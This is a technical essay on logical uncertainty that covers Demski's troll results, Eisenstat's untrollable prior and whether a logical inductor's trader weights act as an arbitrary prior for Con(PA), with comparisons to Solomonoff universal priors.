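Demski's main proof concerns a reasoner who updates on statements of the form "PA proves s", not on s itself. The reasoner's probabilities must respect "and", "or" and "not", and some basic facts about provability. For example, if PA proves both s and "s implies r", then it proves r, and whatever PA proves is true. These rules form a logic called GLS. A program can decide what follows in GLS, but only because GLS has no rules for "every" and "some". In GLS, even "every x equals itself" and "every y equals itself" are unrelated statements.

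The troll can't change this reasoner's probability for Con(PA). If whatever PA proves is true, PA doesn't prove a contradiction, so the reasoner gives Con(PA) probability 1 from the start. That argument doesn't settle the twin prime conjecture, T, so the troll may still be able to change T's probability.

The troll relies on a lemma. If the reasoner gives "PA doesn't refute T" a positive probability, then PA has a theorem y for which

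P(PA proves "T implies y", given that PA doesn't refute T) ≤ 1/2.

Suppose instead that this probability were above 1/2 for every theorem. If a sentence c is refutable, "not c" is a theorem, so "PA proves that T implies not c" would have a probability above 1/2. PA can't prove both that T implies c and that T implies not c, because it would then refute T. So "PA proves that T implies c" would have a probability below 1/2. A program could therefore tell theorems from refutable sentences by computing this probability and checking whether it is above 1/2.

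No program can do this, for much the same reason that no sorter exists. A contrary program could apply the test to a sentence about its own output and then make the answer wrong, and PA can verify that output. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) gives the general form of this fact and notes that it doesn't apply to Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. A program can decide every sentence of that theory, so a computable prior can give all its theorems probability 1 from the start, and a troll can't change the prior by revealing them.

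(Demski's own lemma has "PA doesn't refute y" where the one above has "PA proves 'T implies y'". That version fails for a reasoner who is 75% sure that PA proves only what the logic of provability guarantees, since this reasoner is at least 75% sure that PA refutes none of its theorems. The theorem itself survives, because the rest of the proof needs only the version above.)

Now suppose the reasoner is 80% sure that PA doesn't refute T. The troll searches PA's theorems for a suitable y, and we can suppose that the probability in the lemma is exactly 1/2. Revealing that PA proves "T implies y" removes half of the 80%. It removes none of the other 20%, because if PA refutes T, it proves that T implies anything at all. The remaining weights are 40 and 20, so the probability that PA doesn't refute T falls to

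40 / (40 + 20) = 67%.

The new probabilities obey the same rules, so the troll can find another theorem and do it again:

| Latest revelation | PA doesn't refute T | PA refutes T |
|---|---|---|
| none | 80% | 20% |
| "T implies y1" | 67% | 33% |
| "T implies y2" | 50% | 50% |
| "T implies y3" | 33% | 67% |

If T is true, PA doesn't refute it, so the probability of T is now at most 33%. Ten more revelations would bring it below 0.1%.

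To raise the probability, the troll does the same with the denial of T. Each revelation of the form "not T implies z" at least halves the odds that PA doesn't prove T. If those odds start at 8 to 1, four revelations reduce them to 1 to 2 or lower. The reasoner is then at least 67% sure that PA proves T, and so at least 67% sure of T. All this requires that the reasoner never rule out a proof of T and never rule out a refutation of T. Demski shows that some sentences meet this condition. If none did, a program could again separate theorems from refutable sentences by waiting for the reasoner to rule out a proof or a refutation.

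Updating on the theorems themselves doesn't help. The proof for that case is shorter, and Demski credits Garrabrant with most of it. Some theorem t has a probability of at most 1/2 given x. When a troll reveals "x implies t", x loses at least half of its probability and its denial loses none. This kind of reasoner has no built-in trust in PA, so a troll can also move its probability for Con(PA).

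The troll can use the same trick on a sentence that PA will eventually prove, so the problem remains even if independent sentences don't matter. Until the proof is found, the reasoner can be almost certain that the sentence is false.

### A troll that needs no skill

The troll so far has to search for theorems that the reasoner finds unlikely. In a follow-up from May 2016, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, Demski shows that it can simply go through all of PA's theorems t1, t2, t3 and so on, revealing "x implies t1", "x implies t2", and so on. The argument is easiest to follow for direct updating. After n revelations, the odds of x are

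P(x and t1 and ... and tn) / P(not x).

If the numerator levelled off above zero, then for some m, the remaining theorems would have a joint probability above 75% given x and the first m theorems. Under the same conditions, every theorem would have a probability above 75% and every refutable sentence a probability below 25%. A program could then use these probabilities to tell theorems from refutable sentences, which is impossible. The numerator therefore shrinks to zero, and the probability of x shrinks with it.

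It doesn't help that this troll is entirely predictable, or that the reasoner may have far more computing power. A reasoner who has already proved tn by other means learns nothing from "x implies tn", so it can protect itself by proving the theorems first. But then its own search determines the order in which it learns them, and that order may be just as misleading. This is Demski's main concern, and the troll stands for any bad order in which a reasoner might happen to find proofs.

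Someone at MIRI suggested to Demski that the problem was ignoring where the information comes from. If someone shows us a hundred red balls from a pit, what we should conclude about the rest depends on whether they pick balls at random or pick red ones. Demski had not yet found a good way to model the source of a proof.

### Treating theorems as announcements

Sam Eisenstat found an explicit prior that stays stable as theorems are learned, which Demski presented in January 2018 in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. It gives every sentence φ a positive weight μ(φ), and the weights add up to 1. As in Demski's 2012 prior, we draw sentences at random using these weights and discard any that contradict the ones we have kept. Unlike the 2012 prior, it counts only contradictions that follow from the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A program can always check for these with a truth table, though it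 may take a long time.

The new idea is to treat the sequence of kept sentences as the order in which the reasoner learns facts. When it learns the nth theorem, it conditions on that theorem being the nth sentence in the sequence. Each draw depends only on which sentences came before it, so the updated belief is the result of starting with the learned theorems and continuing to draw. The probability of φ is then the chance that φ appears in the resulting sequence.

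Suppose that the announcements so far leave φ undecided, so that neither φ nor its denial contradicts them. The next draw is φ with a probability of at least μ(φ), and discarding contradictory sentences can only raise that chance. So the probability of φ is at least μ(φ). Similarly, the probability of "not φ" is at least μ(¬φ). Exactly one of the two eventually appears, which gives

μ(φ) ≤ P(φ) ≤ 1 - μ(¬φ).

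If a sentence and its denial each have weight 0.01, the sentence's probability stays between 0.01 and 0.99, whatever the troll reveals. The two weights can differ. In Hahn's description of the 2012 prior, a sentence with ℓ symbols has a weight proportional to 2^(-ℓ). A denial has one more symbol than the original sentence, so its weight is half as large. A sentence with weight 0.01 would then stay between 0.01 and 0.995.

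A small example shows how the new way of updating defeats the old trick. Suppose that φ, 49 other sentences y1 to y49, and the denials of all 50 have a weight of almost 0.01 each, which leaves a negligible amount for everything else. The troll reveals "φ implies y1". Four sentences now matter for φ, and each is equally likely to come up first. Drawing φ settles the matter in its favour. Drawing "not φ" or "not y1" settles it against. Drawing y1 leaves φ and its denial with equal chances. The probability of φ is therefore

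1/4 + (1/4 × 1/2) = 3/8,

or about 38%. If we instead condition on the implication as an ordinary fact, we start with four equally likely combinations of φ and y1 and strike out the one in which φ is true and y1 false, which leaves φ with 1/3. The two methods drift apart as the troll continues:

| Implications revealed | Ordinary conditioning | Eisenstat's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
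| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 2 | 20% | 29% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 49 | less than 1 in 500 trillion | 2% |

With ordinary conditioning, each implication halves the odds of φ again. In Eisenstat's version, an implication lowers the probability of φ only if the process draws the negation of the relevant y before φ. Because the weights add up to 1, the troll runs out of sentences likely enough to be drawn before φ.

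### Why the beliefs settle down

Bounds alone don't stop the probability of φ from swinging forever between 0.01 and 0.99. To show that it converges, we can assume that the announcements never decide φ, since if they do, the probability goes to 0 or 1 and stays there.

We choose a finite set F of sentences that includes φ and its denial, so that the sentences outside F have a total weight of only 0.0001. While φ is undecided, a draw is at least 200 times as likely to be φ or its denial as to be a sentence outside F. The chance of drawing any outside sentence before φ is decided is therefore less than 1%, so we can nearly ignore those sentences.

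F has only finitely many combinations of truth values. Announcements can rule combinations out but never bring them back, so after some day N no more are ruled out. From then on, draws from F follow the same rules whatever else nature announces, and the probability of φ can move by no more than about 1%. A larger F gives a smaller margin, so the probability converges.

The order of nature's announcements affects only the day on which each combination is ruled out, not which combinations survive, so the limit is the same for every order. If the announcements eventually include every theorem of PA, the limit gives each theorem probability 1 and is coherent over PA. Demski's 2012 process produces the same distribution if it uses the same weights, starts with PA's axioms and discards everything that contradicts them.

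That process needs an oracle to detect contradictions, but a program can compute Eisenstat's probabilities on any given day to any accuracy, within a time we can bound in advance. For example, if φ and its negation each have weight 0.01, each draw has at least a 2% chance of settling φ, so the chance that φ is still open after 230 draws is below 1%. The probabilities become coherent over PA only in the limit, so their computability is consistent with the theorem that no computable distribution over PA is coherent.

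### What the prior gains and what it can't learn

Eisenstat's prior is readable, since every probability follows from μ and the list of announcements. It changes only by Bayesian updates on that list, so we can also ask what the reasoner would have believed if a calculation had come out differently. A logical inductor has neither property. Computing the prior's probabilities more precisely brings in no hidden facts about π, which meets Benson-Tilsen's first requirement for a thin prior.

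Bayesian updating may matter less than it seems. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence* (June 2016), Demski distinguishes two ways a reasoner can endorse its future beliefs. In the first, it defers to whatever it will believe after seeing a proof, and so approves of the plans it will make then. In the second, its current conditional probabilities already match those later beliefs. The first implies the second only if the reasoner can predict exactly how it will respond to the proof. A reasoner with more thinking to do usually can't, so it may trust its later self without updating by Bayes' theorem.

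The bounds also protect fewer sentences than the example with 0.01 suggests. The weights add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more. A commenter on Demski's hand-drawn explanation, *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (March 2018), points out that for any fixed margin, a troll can still push all but finitely many sentences past it. Each sentence's probability must eventually settle, but it may first swing almost from 0 to 1. The commenter finds this especially awkward for an infinite family of similar sentences, such as the instances of one general claim, because only a few can have much protection.

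The greatest weakness is that the reasoner hardly learns from patterns. Suppose that nature has announced φ(1) through φ(1,000,000), that μ treats each φ(n) and its negation alike, and that no announcement connects the cases. The reasoner still gives φ(1,000,001) a probability of 50%. An announcement affects later draws only by ruling out sentences that contradict it, and φ(1) doesn't contradict the negation of φ(2). A logical inductor would become nearly certain of such theorems long before they were proved.

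The reasoner doesn't learn from the absence of announcements either. It expects nature to decide every sentence eventually. If φ and its denial each have weight 0.01, it gives at least a 2% chance that the next announcement will be one of the two. By its own estimate, the chance of a thousand announcements without either is less than one in 500 million. If φ is independent of PA, this happens anyway, and the reasoner goes on expecting an announcement as before. It also never notices that the announcements come from a troll. Another commenter calls the method "a bit cheaty" for this reason.

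In *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, Appel (2018) tries to add learning. This version also draws programs at random, and each program accepts or rejects possible continuations of the list of sentences within a time limit. Programs that reject the actual history drop out. When the rest disagree about whether φ or its denial should come next, the side with more weight is more likely to win, and the losing side drops out. Programs that always fit the announced sentences should therefore come to dominate. Appel only sketched arguments for the properties this prior should have, and soon found a gap in one of the arguments. A program can fit the whole history and then reject both φ and its denial, so the reasoner becomes nearly sure that a rule that has always held will one day fail.

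Demski later found a more general obstacle, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020). Suppose that a reasoner believes the announcer is honest, never gives a sentence and its denial more than 50% each, and starts with some positive probability that the announcer is running a particular program that lists all of PA's theorems. If the announcements keep matching that program, its probability eventually passes 50%. The reasoner must then be more than 50% sure that the announcer will eventually state any given theorem, and so that the theorem is true. It cannot also be more than 50% sure of a refutable sentence, because the denial of that sentence is a theorem. The reasoner's beliefs therefore again separate theorems from refutable sentences, so no program can compute them.

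Eisenstat's reasoner escapes only because it can't come to believe that the announcer is listing the theorems of PA. In the discussion under the post, Demski says the result is best seen as showing that Eisenstat's prior can't have "richer learning". Vanessa Kosoy replies that the trouble comes from requiring honesty about everything the announcer will *ever* say, and that honesty about the next thousand announcements may be manageable if the reasoner can use hypotheses that predict some things and leave others open. Demski finds this unsatisfying because such a reasoner couldn't consider that the announcer might always be honest.

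Demski has remained cautious overall. The illustrated post calls logical induction "still the gold standard for logical uncertainty", though Demski hopes that simple sampling processes will come to match more of its properties. In *Radical Probabilism* (2020), Demski accepts that conditioning on the order of announcements makes beliefs converge, but suspects that all such solutions will "either be really dumb, or uncomputable". "Dumb" is a fair description of a reasoner who has seen a million cases of a pattern and still gives the next one a 50% probability. But someone who wants a stable belief about Con(PA), with no hidden calculations behind it, may accept that flaw.

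The construction doesn't give that person a reason to believe one thing about Con(PA) rather than another. Depending on μ, it can produce Alice's probability or Bob's, as Demski's 2012 prior could, and the bounds now protect either one from every troll. For instance, if μ puts a weight of 0.99 on Con(PA), the probability of Con(PA) never falls below 99%, whatever order PA's theorems are learned in.

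## Whether the market of traders is itself an arbitrary prior

A logical inductor does not put weights μ on sentences as Eisenstat's prior does, but the published algorithm starts from a list of traders and gives each one a weight. Commenting on cousin_it's post on the universal prior, Vanessa Kosoy described logical induction as depending, more or less, on a collection of traders and a "prior" over them. Kosoy added that the prices are also ambiguous, since more than one set may work on a given day.

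If the weights act as a prior, someone has already chosen a probability for Con(PA) by writing the algorithm, perhaps without meaning to.

### How much money stands behind a sentence

The algorithm makes a copy of each trader for every possible budget and combines the copies into one trading firm. A copy's *stake* is its weight times its budget, which is the most the firm can lose through that copy. The stakes add up to 2 dollars. The first trader's copies account for 1 dollar of this, the second's for 50 cents, the third's for 25 cents, and so on.

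Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no copy loses more than its budget and that the firm gains at most 1 dollar in any open world. These facts give a lower bound on the limiting price of an independent sentence. Suppose one trader buys Con(PA) on every day that it costs less than q dollars, and never sells. Let s be the total stake of this trader's copies and S the total stake of all traders.

If the price settled below q, the copies would in time spend practically all their money. They would have paid less than q dollars a share, so s dollars would have bought more than s/q shares. PA never refutes Con(PA), so there is always an open world in which each share is worth a dollar. In that world the buyer is up by more than s/q - s dollars, and the other traders are down by at most S - s. The firm as a whole would be up by more than

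(s/q - s) - (S - s) = s/q - S dollars.

If q is s/(S + 1), this comes to exactly 1 dollar, so the firm would gain more than the algorithm allows. A buyer with that value of q therefore ensures that

P∞(Con(PA)) ≥ s/(S + 1).

The limit is at least the buyer's share of the money, if we count the 1 dollar that the firm may gain as money on the other side. This bound needs only an ordinary trader from the list, while the density theorem, which sets the limit exactly, needs an extra trader with unlimited money.

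| Position of the buyer | Buyer's stake | All stakes | Con(PA) ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| First on the list | $1 | $2 | 33% or more |
| First ten places on the list | $1.998 | $2 | 66% or more |
| Extra weight worth $297 | $297 | $299 | 99% or more |

The second row changes only the order of the list. Garrabrant and colleagues require every efficiently computable trader to appear at least once, and they allow repeats. If the first ten places instead go to a trader that buys the denial of Con(PA), the denial's limiting probability is at least 66%, and Con(PA)'s is at most 34%. So the order can move Con(PA)'s limit from one side of 50% to the other, even with the published weights and budgets unchanged.

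The third row changes the weights. The proof that the algorithm works requires every weight to be positive and the stakes to have a finite sum, and the new weights meet both conditions. If we give the extra weight to a trader that buys the negation of Con(PA), the probability of Con(PA) ends at 1% or less.

*Budgets* matter in the same way, because a stake is a weight times a budget. A buyer in twentieth place has a stake of about two millionths of a dollar. Multiplying its budgets by 156 million raises its stake to about 297 dollars, as in the third row. We could also multiply everyone's budgets by a thousand. The single dollar that the firm may gain then has little effect, and a buyer in the first ten places can hold the limit above 99.8%.

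These bounds don't give the actual limit for any natural version of the algorithm. If we list all programs by length in some ordinary programming language, the traders near the top will probably do nothing sensible, and the limit for Con(PA) will depend on what thousands of others do with small stakes. Two programming languages would plausibly give noticeably different limits, but the argument above proves a difference only for lists arranged to produce one.

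### The search for prices

Each day the algorithm goes through possible sets of rational-valued prices and stops at the first one that keeps the firm's gain small enough. Many sets usually qualify, so the day's prices depend on the order in which the algorithm tries them. This order can also change the limit of the prices, at least for some lists of traders.

Suppose that one trader, the follower, has the first ten places on the list. On day 1 it trades a hundredth of a share in Con(PA). The algorithm lets the firm gain up to 50 cents that day, so such a small trade can't rule out any price, and the search stops at whichever price it tries first, whether that is 70 cents or 30 cents. From day 2, if the day 1 price was 70 cents, the follower buys whenever Con(PA) costs less than 65 cents. If it was 30 cents, the follower sells whenever Con(PA) costs more than 35 cents. For day 1 prices between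 70 and 30 cents, its orders shift gradually from buying to selling.

By the same reasoning, Con(PA) ends at 65% or more after the first search and at 35% or less after the second. Both runs use identical traders, weights and budgets.

This doesn't conflict with the theorem that we can change a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days and still have a logical inductor. The theorem is about changing prices in the records afterwards, which leaves the later prices as they were, whereas later traders can respond if the search picks a different price during the run. Every list contains some traders that respond to early prices, so the order of the search plausibly matters for natural lists too, but this argument doesn't prove it.

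The choice of complexity class is less troubling. The criterion protects only against traders whose programs run in polynomial time, a limit that *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* calls "rather arbitrary". We can get a market that protects against exponential-time traders by reading an ordinary market's prices only on a sparse sequence of days, such as days 2, 4, 8 and 16. The nth of these is day 2^n, and time polynomial in 2^n is exponential in n. The prices on those days converge to the same limit as the full sequence, so moving to a stronger class in this way doesn't change the limiting probability of any independent sentence.

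### Why the weights are not an ordinary prior

Kosoy put "prior" in quotation marks because more than one trader can be important for understanding the same environment. In an ordinary Bayesian prior, each hypothesis describes the whole world, at most one is true, and each one's weight is the probability that it is true. Traders don't have to describe the whole world, and many of them can be right at once.

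Scott Garrabrant gave an example in the same discussion. Suppose every even-numbered bit of an infinite sequence is 1, and no program can predict the odd-numbered bits. We add a hypothesis that somehow predicts all the odd bits correctly. It can gain weight through these predictions, then use that weight to assign a 90% probability to the next even bit being 0. It loses some weight when that bit turns out to be 1, but it regains the weight on the odd bits and can do the same again.

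cousin_it replied that this is a complaint about Bayesian updating in general, and gave a version in which no hypothesis misbehaves on purpose. We can simplify it to two hypotheses with equal weight. One is certain that the even bits are all 1 and treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses. The other knows every odd bit and treats the even bits as fair coin tosses. As in cousin_it's counterexample about strings of 0s, the weight of the first hypothesis goes back and forth between a half and a third. It is a third before each even bit, so the probability that this bit is 1 is

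(1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

After a million even bits that were all 1, the mixture still gives the next one 67%.

In a market, a trader could buy "the next even bit is 1" for 67 cents and gain 33 cents each time, without predicting the odd bits. As it grows richer, it pushes the price towards a dollar. Garrabrant argues that logical induction lets a hypothesis show that it predicts one pattern well, and the whole market then predicts that pattern correctly, even if we add many other traders. Solomonoff's method may also get such cases right, but Garrabrant argues that this would be because of the particular hypotheses it uses, not how it combines them.

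A trader's weight is therefore its starting budget. The trader's later influence depends on what it has earned, and for sentences that PA settles, the starting weights matter less and less.

The comparison with a prior fits Con(PA) much better. The trader who knows about even bits gets rich because the bits arrive and the shares pay out. Nobody gets rich by being right about Con(PA), so a trader who holds its price too low never loses money to a better-informed one.

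Traders' earnings elsewhere can still affect the price of Con(PA). The stakes total 2 dollars and the firm gains at most 1, so the traders' combined weighted wealth never exceeds 3 dollars in any open world. A trader who predicts theorems well takes money from those who predict them badly, and can then spend it on Con(PA). The limiting price may therefore depend partly on which traders were good at predicting theorems, which is a form of the hidden updating that worries Benson-Tilsen.

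Traders that predict theorems well may not tend to be right about Con(PA). One trader might predict theorems by reasoning from PA together with Con(PA), and another by reasoning from PA together with the negation of Con(PA). Both sets of axioms are consistent, so PA never refutes anything that either trader derives. One trader may find useful theorems faster and so earn more, but no known theorem about logical inductors implies that it will be the one that assumes Con(PA).

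### Averaging two inductors

Suppose Carol can't decide between Alice's probabilities and Bob's. She can average them. If both are coherent, the average is coherent, and if both come from universal priors, the average is again a universal prior. The average of two logical inductors is not always a logical inductor, which is another way a market differs from a prior.

*The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* gives a counterexample in which one inductor is much stronger than the other. The stronger inductor already prices certain true sentences at about a dollar and certain false ones at about zero, while the weaker one prices them all at about 50 cents. The average price is then about 75 cents for the true sentences and 25 cents for the false ones, so a trader can tell from it which sentences are true and buy them for less than they will pay out. The trader could not do this against either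 inductor alone.

A comment under the post asks whether the average would work if each market could also withstand traders who see the other's prices. Another comment describes a restricted kind of trader for which averaging does work once the weights are fixed, in the sense that the average of forecasts that withstand all such traders also withstands them.

Sam Eisenstat asked whether the average of two *limits* is always the limit of some logical inductor, a question that matters more for Con(PA). This can't be true for every weighting of the two, because there are uncountably many weightings and only countably many logical inductors. The reply to Eisenstat leaves open whether it is true for weightings that a program can compute, such as 50–50. For a single sentence, the answer is yes. If two inductors' limits are 99% and 1%, the average is 50%, and by the density theorem some inductor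 has that limit.

### Solomonoff's universal priors

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction involves a similar arbitrary choice, and its supporters have a well-known reply. A universal prior depends on a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. The probability of a string is roughly the chance that the machine's output begins with that string if we feed it random bits. Sterkenburg explains in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that choosing the machine amounts to choosing the weights in a mixture of hypotheses, just as whoever writes the logical induction algorithm chooses the weights of the traders.

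The choice of machine can make a large difference. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) compares a natural machine with a "gruesome" one, for which "ten zeros and then ones forever" has a shorter program than "zeros forever". After ten zeros, a reasoner using the natural machine expects another zero, while one using the gruesome machine expects a one.

The reply is that any two universal priors dominate each other, meaning that each gives every finite string at least some fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it. This holds because the machines that define the priors can imitate each other. If a 10-bit translation program makes machine A behave like machine B, A's prior gives every string at least 2^(-10), or about a thousandth, of the probability B's prior gives it. A translation program in the other direction gives a similar bound for B.

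A bounded factor matters little in a long run of predictions. Suppose that we measure errors by log loss, the same -log P as in Williamson's argument, and that one prior gives every string at least 1/99 of what another does. Then its total log loss is never more than

log2(99) = 6.6 bits

greater than the other's, whether it predicts a hundred bits or a billion. By a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins from 1962, two such reasoners who see the bits one after another will also, with probability 1 by their own lights, come to agree about everything still to come.

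### Whether inductor limits dominate each other

Garrabrant asked whether the same is true of universal inductors, the logical inductors with no axioms. If P∞ and P′∞ are the limits of two of them, is there always a constant c above zero such that

P′∞(σ) > c × P∞(σ) for every finite string σ?

Suppose that one limit gives Con(PA) 99% and the other gives it 1%. These probabilities differ by a factor of 99, so c would have to be below 1/99. Some c works for any finite list of strings, because both limits give every finite string a positive probability. But a single c may not work for the infinitely many strings of all lengths, because the ratio between the two limits' probabilities could grow without bound as the strings get longer.

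Garrabrant posed the question in 2016, and it appears to be still open. Several nearby facts narrow it down.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limit of every universal inductor dominates the universal prior, and hence every computable distribution. If two limits diverge, the difference must be something that no computable distribution contains. For example, we can't make them diverge by having one inductor predict mostly 1s and the other mostly 0s, because each will still assign some fixed fraction of its probability to what the other predicts.

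The universal prior, for its part, does not dominate the limit of any universal inductor. We can match the bits with the sentences of arithmetic and look at the strings that are completions of PA. By non-dogmatism for infinite lists, an inductor's limit gives these strings a positive probability in total. The universal prior gives them zero. A program can approximate the universal prior by estimates that only ever rise, so if it gave them a positive probability, a program that makes random choices would have a positive chance of writing out a completion of PA, which is impossible. (This is also a problem for cousin_it's proposal. The probability of the first n axioms of PA shrinks to zero as n grows, so conditioning on them can give erratic results.)

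The proof for universal priors relies on those rising estimates, so it doesn't carry over to inductors. We might try to make one inductor dominate another by giving it a trader that buys any string its own market prices far below the other's. But the other inductor's prices can fall as well as rise, and when its price for a string falls, the trader can be left with shares it should not have bought. This happens only finitely often for each string, but there are infinitely many strings, and the trader may run out of money before it reaches the ones that matter. This shows only that the obvious proof fails, and the answer could still be yes for some other reason.

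Even if the answer is yes, no single constant works for all pairs of inductors. By the density theorem, two inductors can assign Con(PA) limiting probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%, or 99.9999% and 0.0001%, so the factor for a pair can be arbitrarily large.

### What agreement up to a constant would settle

Sterkenburg points out that once we fix two universal machines, one constant bounds the ratio between the probabilities they give to any string, but if we fix the string first and then choose the machines, that ratio "can be literally anything". The second case applies to people who want a probability for Con(PA), because they have one sentence and are still choosing an inductor. The density theorem already settles that case. Garrabrant's question is about the first case, where the inductors are fixed and the sentences vary.

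The convergence theorem doesn't help here either. It applies to reasoners who see every bit of the sequence, and PA's theorems never reveal the bit for Con(PA). Suppose two reasoners agree about all the other bits and treat them as independent of this one, but one gives it a 99% chance of being 1 and the other gives it 1%. Their distributions dominate each other with a factor of 99. Revealing the bit would make their log losses differ by 6.6 bits, but it is never revealed, so neither reasoner is penalized for it.

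A proof of mutual domination would still be useful. Two limits that dominate each other assign probability zero to the same events, including events that involve infinitely many sentences. For example, if one universal inductor gave some infinite string a positive probability in the limit, all of them would. The set of complete theories with positive probability in the limit would then not depend on the list of traders, though the probability of each theory still might.

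Neth argues that even Solomonoff's supporters can't rely on convergence if they also want a usable method. When critics object that the choice of machine is arbitrary, supporters reply that all universal priors converge. They also accept that no program can compute a universal prior, but say that programs can approximate one. Neth's dilemma is that these approximations need not converge, so the first reply doesn't cover them.

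The argument uses a construction due to Hilary Putnam. For any computable prior, we can write a program that repeatedly outputs whichever bit the prior makes less likely to come next. The prior never gives the next bit of this sequence more than 50%, so it gives the whole sequence probability zero. Another computable prior may give the same sequence a positive probability. For instance, if the first prior treats all bits as fair coin tosses, Putnam's program can output zeros forever, and a second prior may give that sequence probability one. According to a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which Neth cites, if one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first prior must also give positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence.

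Logical inductors avoid part of this dilemma because their prices are computable every day, and many of their guarantees, such as the one about distant digits of π, apply directly to those prices. A supporter therefore doesn't need separate arguments for the limit and the daily prices. For Con(PA), though, the guarantees apply only to the limit. Even a proof that all limits dominate each other would not restrict the price of Con(PA) on any day that a person could look it up.

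Sterkenburg makes a related criticism of the advice to treat a universal prior as an ideal and approximate it. Any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to *some* universal prior, since we can choose a machine that runs that method first, so the advice rules out no computable method. Advice to approximate a logical inductor has the same problem, because any finite list of daily prices is the beginning of some logical inductor.

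Supporters of Solomonoff's theory could answer that some machines are more natural than others. Sterkenburg replies that the theory justifies all universal priors equally, so an argument for a natural machine goes beyond it and looks much like an argument for particular assumptions about the world. Moving a buyer of Con(PA) to the top of the list of traders would require a similar argument. The obvious one is that PA's axioms are true of the whole numbers, and anyone who accepts it has a reason to believe Con(PA) without consulting the market.
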